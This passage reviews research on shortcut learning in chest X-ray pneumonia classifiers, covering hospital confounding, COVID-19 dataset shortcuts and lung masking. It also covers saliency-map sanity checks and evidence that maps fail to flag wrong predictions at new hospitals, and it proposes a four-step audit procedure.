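The best-known real case, and one of the earliest, comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They knew of no previous study that had tested whether networks for reading X-rays work on data from other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

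The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of the two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana X-rays only as an external test. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
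| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly worse at the outside hospital in three of the five comparisons. The other two involved Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real drop there could easily have gone unnoticed.

The network that scored 0.931 when tested on both hospitals together scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. Its advantage appeared only in the mixed test, where knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps a lot in predicting pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861.

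To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network had an AUROC of 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 on new patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the pooled AUROC to 0.899 but lowered the Indiana AUROC to 0.641.

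The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Using X-rays from only one hospital would not have removed the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%).

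The study's class activation maps came from the network that identified hospitals, not from the pneumonia classifier. The researchers examined maps of 100 NIH X-rays, each divided into a 7×7 grid. On average, 36 of the 49 cells each contained enough evidence to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, and in some images the map was strongest over a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. So many cells indicated NIH that the researchers had to subtract the average to make the token stand out.

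Later papers often overstate what this study showed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, for example, describes a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. Zech and colleagues showed that their pneumonia model exploited differences between hospitals and that a network can recognise a hospital by its token, but not that the pneumonia model used the token. The model could have identified the hospital without it, because most of the image contained evidence of where it was taken.

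### COVID-19 and the borrowed negatives

In 2020 many groups built COVID-19 classifiers with positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers to see what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their first collection combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with negative images from ChestX-ray14. In the second, the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate repositories.

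The classifiers did well on new images from their own collection. Those trained on the first collection lost half their predictive performance on the second, Spanish collection, and those trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely to have been caused by patients whose disease wasn't visible on their X-rays.

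The researchers then made saliency maps with expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. This time the maps came from the disease classifier itself, and the researchers then tested them by editing X-rays.

Swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image raised the odds of COVID-19 that the model assigned to the negative image about a million-fold and lowered those for the positive image by a factor of about 280. In a control test that swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear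 in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These tests used only a few images, so they show that the model could respond strongly to the markers but not how often it did.

To look for differences that the maps might have missed, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into images that resembled positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed markers and borders, but also how white the lungs were. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. The classifiers had probably learned some real signs of disease along with the shortcuts.

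The study also weakened the case for relying on external validation alone. In both collections, patients' positions differed in a similar way between positive and negative images, so a model that used position as a shortcut could keep some of its performance on the external data. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed from front to back or back to front, in X-rays from either collection. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from detecting the disease.

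Later work attributes much of the problem to the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, differed in sharpness and contrast. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four large chest X-ray datasets in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of dataset. But auditing has not become routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a 2026 study of a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia, acknowledges that it included no Grad-CAM maps and no tests on markers, borders or X-rays with the lungs hidden.

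### Hiding the lungs

Both of these studies needed some idea of what the shortcut might be. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) avoided needing one by hiding the area where the disease should be and measuring what a network could still predict. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and lung outlines drawn by software. They trained separate networks on five versions of the images: the full image, the lungs blacked out along their outline, the lungs blacked out with a rectangle, only the outlined lungs, and only the rectangle containing the lungs.

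The AUROC for pneumonia was still 0.74 when a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam reached 0.60, so the rest of the image must have contained further clues. A radiology resident read a sample of the X-rays and found only two of the 35 cases of the five conditions under study in the images with hidden lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart that was still in view. When the same procedure was used to hide the optic disc in eye photographs, networks detected glaucoma at close to chance, which shows that masking does not by itself produce good scores.

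The 0.74 shows that there is information about the label outside the lungs, but an ordinary classifier might not use it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also took the networks they had trained on full images and tested them on altered ones. These networks did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs, where their AUROC for pneumonia was near or below 0.5. Part of the failure may be that lungs cut out along their outline look unlike anything in the training data. The networks did considerably better when the cutout was a rectangle that included some of the surroundings. But they also worked on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, even though those are unlike the training data too.

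Little of what the networks had learned from outside the lungs was useful on other data. On full X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the networks trained on images with a rectangle covering the lungs had an AUROC for pneumonia of 0.52, barely above chance. Those trained on full images had an AUROC of only 0.62.

### An audit in four steps

These studies suggest starting a check of a classifier with saliency maps and ending it with a test on patients from another hospital. The maps come first because they take little effort to produce and can point to features nobody had listed.

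The developer inspects maps for several hundred X-rays, including correct flags, false positives and missed cases from every scanner and ward. A clinician who sees a biased model's maps one patient at a time is much less likely to notice a pattern. The saliency method should already have passed randomisation tests, which check that its maps change when random weights replace the network's learned ones. It is safer to use two methods, including one with finer resolution than Grad-CAM, which can miss a small marker.

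Averaging all the maps into one works only if the shortcut is always in the same place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) criticises earlier automated methods for assuming this. It also describes an older approach, in which software groups similar maps and people inspect each group. The developer and a radiologist should inspect the groups together. If a large group of flagged X-rays shows heat outside the lungs, deployment should be put on hold, but this does not yet justify rejecting the model.

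To form a hypothesis about what the model relies on, the developer asks a radiologist whether the highlighted area could have any bearing on pneumonia, and asks the radiographers who take the X-rays what the marker, border or text is and which patients get it. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek likewise advise researchers to work with clinicians to identify the confounders a model might use. The developer then counts how often the feature appears in X-rays with and without a pneumonia label. If it is equally common in both groups, the model can't have used it as a simple shortcut.

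The developer should also test how well a simple model predicts pneumonia from hospital, ward, scanner, age and sex alone. If it does nearly as well as the classifier on the same patients, deployment should stop, because nobody can tell what the image adds. Zech and colleagues ran a check of this kind, using a rule based on hospital rates that had an AUROC of 0.861, but only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

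A map can show where a model's evidence seems to lie, but it cannot establish what caused the prediction, as *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) stresses. The developer therefore covers the suspected feature in X-rays that have it, adds it to X-rays that lack it, and scores the images again, making the same changes with random patches of equal size for comparison. The tutorial *When Explanations Lie* used a network that relied on bright corner squares. Greying out those corners in one pneumonia image reduced its pneumonia probability from almost 1 to 0.40. The tutorial warns that an unchanged score on one image would not have ruled out reliance on the corners, so the developer needs to repeat the test on hundreds of images. Generative software can make subtler edits than a grey square, and *RoentMod* describes a model built to alter chest X-rays for this purpose.

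Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure a model's reliance on a suspected feature by adding it to images that the model assigns to other classes and counting how often the prediction switches to the class linked with the feature. A model that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the shortcut, and one that switched less than 10% of the time counted as normal. Those limits suited an experiment with deliberately extreme models, but the 10% limit is too lenient for a clinic, where a marker that caused false positives in 9% of healthy patients would be a serious fault. Deployment should stop if adding the feature changes the model's flags clearly more often than adding the random patches does. The developer must then retrain the model and repeat the audit from the start, since the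 retrained model may learn a different shortcut.

Staff at a hospital that supplied no training data, preferably the one that intends to use the model, should test it on their own patients with the threshold already fixed. AUROC alone is not enough, as the network with a sensitivity below 1% at its old threshold showed. The hospital should decide beforehand what sensitivity and specificity it needs and reject the model if it falls short. It should also report results separately by scanner, by ward, and for patients who have the suspected feature without pneumonia or pneumonia without the feature, as in the last two rows of the toy example.

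The test needs enough patients with pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the jointly trained network's AUROC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885, which is too wide to be much use for a decision. A good result at the new hospital doesn't outweigh a failure in the editing test, because the same shortcut can work at both hospitals.

### Shortcuts that survive the audit

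Some shortcuts, such as scanner noise, sharpness and contrast, affect the whole image, so a map of a model that relies on them may highlight everything or follow the anatomy. Sourget and colleagues found that SHAP maps for X-rays without lungs highlighted areas near the edge of the image for no reason they could see. They warn that a method that explains one image at a time may miss a pattern that a scanner leaves on all its images. Covering a region doesn't reveal these shortcuts either, because they remain in the rest of the image.

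The better test for a diffuse shortcut is to change the property across the whole image, for instance by giving all X-rays the same contrast, and have the classifier score the images again. *Training certified detectives* instead tests the dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images with an AUROC significantly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut.

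Other shortcuts lie inside the lung, so a map that highlights them looks sensible. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to remove the air around a collapsed lung. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the patients who still need the diagnosis are those without one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network trained on ChestX-ray14 detected collapsed lung with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them.

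Hiding the lungs also hides the drain, and external validation may not expose a model's reliance on it because hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues made the same point about pneumonia and portable scanners: a model that exploits common medical practice may work well at every hospital and still have little clinical use. To find such a shortcut, someone has to record which X-rays contain the device and compare the model's results on X-rays with and without it. Even then, a sign of disease and a shortcut can be in the same part of the image. In the eye photographs, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but Sourget and colleagues found evidence that the network was responding to the disc's size, which alone does not indicate glaucoma.

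Adebayo and colleagues studied the shortcuts that are hardest to find, those nobody has thought of. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then compared these networks' maps with those of normal networks, using four gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

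When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the maps generally marked it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so heat on a tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it until someone changes the tag and rescores the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. The researchers concluded that on X-rays without the tag, the maps were no use for detecting the network's reliance on it. This last test is harsher than most audits, because a developer who samples X-rays from the training hospital will usually get some with tags.

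The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for the flawed classifier was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. Telling participants about possible shortcuts did not change the median rating among those who saw maps. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Radiologists and developers who work together on X-rays might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

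Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They also criticised the similarity measure because, in one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. They proposed having a program read the maps instead. For each artificial shortcut, they trained 200 networks to classify simple computer-drawn shapes, 100 that relied on the shortcut and 100 that did not. They then used the Integrated Gradients maps of 140 of these networks to train a program to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the other 60. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that did not contain the shortcut and whose maps looked normal to a person.

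This result contradicts the claim that maps contain no trace of an unseen shortcut, at least for simple shapes. It gives an auditor little help, because the program had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it had to detect. A hospital has one classifier and does not know which shortcut to build into another 70 to train such a program.

Looking at the X-rays themselves may therefore be as useful as looking at the maps. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that screens a large collection before training and picks out X-rays for people to review. Zech and colleagues learned how their network could separate Mount Sinai's departments so easily by reviewing X-rays manually. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their X-rays with the colours inverted, so air appeared white.

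## Testing whether the maps can be relied on

A developer auditing a model needs maps that reflect what the model learned. A clinician using a map as a warning needs it to look different when the model is wrong. Researchers have tested both properties. They have also tested whether the map highlights the disease, which is easier to measure. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it means little to call a map validated without naming the test and the standard for passing it.

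### Does the map point at the disease?

Researchers test whether saliency maps are reliable by comparing them with outlines drawn by radiologists. The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of findings for which the map's hottest point falls inside the outline. A stricter measure, intersection over union, divides the area covered by both the map and the outline by the area covered by at least one of them. If the map highlights 100 pixels, the outline contains 100, and 50 pixels are in both, the result is 50/150, or 0.33.

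To pass, a map should do about as well as a second radiologist and clearly better than a map that is the same for every patient, since such a map contains no information about the individual X-ray.

CheXlocalize is a set of radiologists' outlines of findings on CheXpert images, including 668 test X-rays, that allows saliency maps to be compared with a second group of radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own and marked the most representative point of each finding. The accompanying study tested seven map methods, and Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best. Averaged over ten findings, its overlap with the reference was still 24% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate (how often the map's hottest point fell inside the reference outline) was 29% lower. It did worst on small, elongated and irregular findings, as expected from its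 coarse grid. The network detected tubes and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' points.

CheXlocalize has no outlines for pneumonia because the team regarded it as a clinical diagnosis, not a radiological one. The closest substitute is consolidation, where Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice that of the second group of radiologists. But the radiologists' overlap was low, because experts often disagree about where a hazy white area ends, and Grad-CAM did not significantly beat them on hit rate for any finding. The team also averaged its maps over many versions of the network, which improved the overlap for every finding, so a hospital that runs a single network should expect less overlap.

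Chapagai and colleagues used the same outlines to test two single networks, the DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer whose maps were described earlier. On 520 findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Across all the outlines and boxes at each hospital, the DenseNet's hit rate was 54.1% at Stanford, 48.7% at NIH, where it was trained, and 32.7% in Hanoi. Its hit rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at NIH but 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. The heart lies in roughly the same place in everyone, so a map can hit it while containing very little information about the patient.

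In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured how well a fixed map can perform. They used the boxes in the RSNA Pneumonia dataset, so theirs is the most direct test for pneumonia. Their main network had an AUROC of 0.936. They scored each of eight map methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the box, recall is the share of the box that is highlighted, and the area summarises both over every cut-off for "highlighted". A perfect map scores 1.

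The researchers made the fixed map by averaging all the boxes in the training and validation data, which produced two warm patches. Used unchanged on every test X-ray, this map scored 0.465 for matching the radiologists' boxes, higher than seven of the eight methods, including Grad-CAM. Only XRAI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that adds up attributions over whole regions, beat it, with 0.519. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients scored lowest, at 0.160.

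RetinaNet, a network trained on the boxes, scored 0.596, and Arun and colleagues recommend such a detector for locating the disease. Using it did not reduce accuracy on this dataset, where its AUROC was 0.949. But if a hospital runs the detector beside a separate classifier, the box shows where the detector found pneumonia, not why the classifier flagged the X-ray. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), whose test images include X-rays of collapsed lungs, reports that bigger classifiers do not consistently produce better-localised explanations.

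A low score could be the fault of either the map or the model. Faithful maps of the toy model that relied on a metal marker would show heat in the corner, outside every radiologist's outline. A developer who rejected the map method because of the low score would discard the tool that had found the shortcut. A high score is also limited evidence, because radiologists outline disease only where it exists. The test therefore excludes false positives, the cases where a clinician most needs a warning.

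### Does the map depend on the trained model?

Arun and colleagues also scored maps from a network with random weights, whose AUROC was 0.5. Its SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients maps matched the pneumonia boxes better than the trained network's maps did. The two networks' plain Integrated Gradients maps did not differ significantly. Maps can evidently agree with radiologists to some extent even when the network detects pneumonia no better than chance.

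Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard test for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They start with a trained network and its map for one image. They replace the learned weights in the top layer with random ones, then do the same to each lower layer in turn, remaking the map each time, until no learned weights remain. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. In a second version, they shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of the original. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

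Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels but discards the negative ones at each step. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a model or training data. On a chest X-ray, such a program would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of an opacity, and a reader could easily mistake the result for evidence.

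Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In one photograph, the outline of the bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been replaced with random ones, although the signs of the map values were scrambled almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For example, with a black baseline, three pixels with values of 10, 1 and 0 and average gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 have map values of 2, 0.3 and 0. If random weights change the gradients to −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, the map values become −4, 0.1 and 0. An overlay that ignores the sign ranks the three pixels in the same order both times, because the differences in pixel value outweigh the changes in gradient. Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test can therefore depend on how the software displays the map.

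The test also needs a threshold for how much the map must change. Arun and colleagues measured change with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. They set the threshold at the average similarity within 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. To pass, the map from the fully randomised network had to be less similar to the original than this threshold, meaning that randomising all the weights changed the map more than switching to another patient did on average. The table gives their results on the pneumonia data, and its last two columns cover maps from separately trained networks.

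| Method | Beats the average box | Similarity after randomisation (limit) | Depends on the weights | Similarity above 0.5 with a second network of the same design | Similarity above 0.5 with a different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | No | 0.173 (0.200) | Yes | No | No |
| SmoothGrad | No | 0.253 (0.315) | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.230 (0.212) | No | No | No |
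| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | No | 0.324 (0.600) | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.369 (0.542) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XRAI | Yes | 0.723 (0.646) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | 0.234 (0.299) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | 0.494 (0.564) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

XRAI, the only method that beat the average box, failed the randomisation test. On a second dataset, of collapsed lungs, XRAI again located the disease best, but it and four other methods failed the randomisation test.

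Guided Backpropagation passed here, although it had failed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Arun and colleagues judged the method only on the fully randomised network, and they note that the map stayed above the limit until the last layer's weights were randomised. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also state the rule for passing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result also depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The researchers made pictures containing two objects and trained one network to name the first and another to name the second. Both the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that decided the label, and both passed. A developer can set up a similar test on chest X-rays by adding two harmless marks and training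 networks that each respond to one of them.

The last two columns of the table concern repeatability. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice, reaching AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.940, and compared the maps from the two copies. XRAI maps had a similarity of 0.836 and SmoothGrad maps only 0.270. Two RetinaNets reached 0.802, a demanding comparison because both were trained with boxes showing where to look. The threshold of 0.5 is low, because Grad-CAM maps of two different patients had an average similarity of 0.542. Maps from two copies of a network could therefore pass it without sharing anything specific to the patient.

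Low repeatability matters in a clinic because a software update could move the bright patch on an X-ray whose score has barely changed. It does not prove that the maps are unfaithful, since two networks with the same AUROC may rely on different evidence, in which case their maps should differ. High repeatability doesn't prove that a method is good either, because an edge detector gives the same map of an X-ray whatever the network has learned. Repeatability is evidence for a method only if the method has also passed the randomisation test, and XRAI had not passed it on the pneumonia data.

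### Does the map warn of a wrong prediction?

A clinician has no radiologist's outline to compare the map with, so it would help if some feature of the map were more common when the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues looked for such a feature in a November 2026 study. They know of no earlier test of whether maps reveal individual errors at a new hospital better than the model's own confidence does.

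Both networks were trained on NIH data and tested on 25,554 X-rays: 21,834 from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made one decision per finding on each X-ray, with twelve findings for the NIH and Hanoi images and eight for the Stanford images, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. The main question was whether the maps could be used to tell correct flags from false positives.

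Their measure, anatomical enrichment, shows how strongly a map concentrates on the chest. Software first outlines a region that contains the lungs and the heart. Enrichment is the share of the map's heat inside that region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region covers 60% of an X-ray and contains 90% of the heat, enrichment is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If a model relies on a corner marker and only 30% of the heat lies inside the same region, enrichment is 0.5. Heat spread evenly over the whole image gives exactly 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tighter crop would otherwise make every map look better.

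If sensible-looking maps accompanied correct decisions, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The researchers measured this with an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one. They also calculated an AUROC for the model's confidence, measured by how far the score was above the threshold. They then built an error detector from that confidence and how little the score changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted one version with enrichment and one without on half of the NIH test patients, and compared the two on the other half and at the new hospitals.

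| Network and test site | Wrong flags | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of confidence | Change in the detector's AUROC when enrichment is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 5,908 of 9,296 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 226 of 480 | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 656 of 1,160 | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 6,267 of 9,603 | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
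| Transformer, Stanford | 330 of 679 | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 946 of 1,502 | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance at separating correct flags from wrong ones, except for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and confidence did better in every row. For both networks at every site, the 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 from adding enrichment. The maps of wrong flags looked as good as those of correct ones. For the DenseNet, median enrichment lay between 1.55 and 1.67 for both kinds of flag, and fewer than 3% of flags fell below 1, so a rule that rejected maps with heat outside the chest would have rejected almost none.

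Confidence is a modest guide to which flags are correct. About 57% of the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

The choice of Grad-CAM did not cause the poor results. The researchers repeated the analysis with LIME and SHAP on up to 500 X-rays per site. For the transformer, both methods stayed near chance at every hospital. For the DenseNet, both were at or below chance at NIH and somewhat above it in Hanoi, the same pattern as Grad-CAM.

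Maps contained some information about missed findings. When the DenseNet failed to flag a disease that was present, its evidence was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the disease was absent. The evidence in these cases fell just short of the threshold, and the model's confidence was already enough to identify most of them. After the researchers refitted the detector with labels from each new hospital, enrichment raised its AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. A hospital can obtain this gain only by labelling its own cases, and refitting still gave no improvement for wrong flags.

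### What changed between hospitals

Among the DenseNet's flags at NIH with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps (higher enrichment) were slightly more often wrong, so the detector fitted there treated high enrichment as a small sign of error. In Hanoi, high enrichment was a sign of a correct flag. The detector therefore adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction, and its AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.646. A hospital that had calibrated its map check this way before deployment would have been better off without the check.

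Much of this reversal probably comes from which findings the network flagged and how often it was wrong about each. Suppose a network flags only enlarged hearts, whose maps always have an enrichment of 1.9, and infiltration, whose maps always have 1.4. At one hospital, 20 of 100 heart flags and 60 of 100 infiltration flags are correct. At another, 80 of 100 heart flags and 30 of 100 infiltration flags are correct. The AUROC of enrichment is 0.29 at the first hospital and 0.75 at the second, even though enrichment can't separate correct flags from wrong ones within either finding. The real data are similar. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The hospitals also differed in label quality and patient positioning, so the mix of findings may not be the whole explanation.

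The failure of thresholds to transfer was more damaging. This DenseNet was the network whose sensitivity for oedema fell below 1%. At the threshold chosen on NIH data, its sensitivity was 0.424 at NIH but 0.008 at Stanford, where it detected one of the 121 patients with oedema. The transformer detected none of them, although its AUROC was still 0.76.

AUROC can hold up in this way because it depends only on the order of the scores. If two patients with oedema score 0.6 and 0.5 and two without it score 0.3 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.4 separates them perfectly. If every score is half as large at the next hospital, the order is the same and the AUROC is still 1, but nobody passes the threshold. A map shown only for flagged patients gives no warning about the others. Errors can also go the other way. The transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis at Stanford rose from 0.495 to 0.700. The remedy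 is to choose the threshold again on a local sample.

The DenseNet's maps also did not reveal how much pneumonia it missed in Hanoi. Pneumonia was one of its harder findings even at NIH, with an AUROC of 0.785, lower than for any other finding except infiltration. In Hanoi, 246 X-rays had a pneumonia label and the network raised 26 pneumonia flags, so its sensitivity was at most 11% even if every flag was correct. Yet median enrichment for pneumonia flags was 1.735 at NIH and 1.767 in Hanoi, a difference well within chance. The transformer's pneumonia maps had less heat in the chest than an even spread would give, with medians of 0.607 and 0.459, so they would have looked poor at both hospitals.

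The DenseNet's 26 pneumonia flags in Hanoi are too few to show how well its maps would detect wrong ones. The researchers analysed a finding separately only if it had at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. The conclusion that maps don't reveal errors at a new hospital comes from pooling many findings, so applying it to pneumonia is an inference. The inference is reasonable because enrichment beat chance in only 3 of the 20 combinations of finding and hospital that had enough flags for the DenseNet, and in none of the 23 for the transformer.

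### Why a map can pass the randomisation test and miss the errors

Both networks passed the randomisation test. On 200 NIH X-rays, replacing the weights of the final scoring layer left almost no correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps (0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer). The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but they still failed to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

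A map can pass the randomisation test and still not help readers detect errors, because the test compares two networks on the same X-ray, while error detection compares two X-rays on the same network. Suppose a network has learned to respond to white areas at the base of the lung. Randomising its weights will change its map completely. With its weights intact, it flags oedema there for the same reason it flags pneumonia, so the two maps look alike. The map does not show how the white area relates to the disease, which is where the mistake lies.

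A better measure than enrichment might still give a useful result. Enrichment measures only whether heat falls on the chest, so a map that marks the left lung when the opacity is in the right one can score as high as a correct map. Chapagai and colleagues found large disagreement between map methods and suggest that measuring this disagreement might give different results from enrichment. They did not test maps designed for transformers.

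The noisy NIH labels are another weakness. Some of the "false positives" at NIH are probably real findings that the text-mining software missed. Their maps would rightly look convincing, which makes enrichment appear less useful there than it is. Mislabeling by the software cannot explain the result at Stanford, where radiologists supplied the labels and enrichment was no better than chance. The researchers also did not run a reader study. A radiologist who sees a map may notice things that the enrichment score omits, or may be misled by a map with a neutral score.

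### Auditing a model and reassuring a doctor

These results bear on a 2021 argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. As *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, explanations can be useful for understanding a model in general but not for judging a single case, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on unwarranted intuition. A doctor who sees heat on the right lower lobe and thinks "yes, that is where I would look" has learned that the map is plausible, but in Chapagai and colleagues' data, maps were about equally plausible for correct and wrong flags. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly warns that a persuasive explanation may raise clinicians' trust without making them any better at telling correct output from incorrect.

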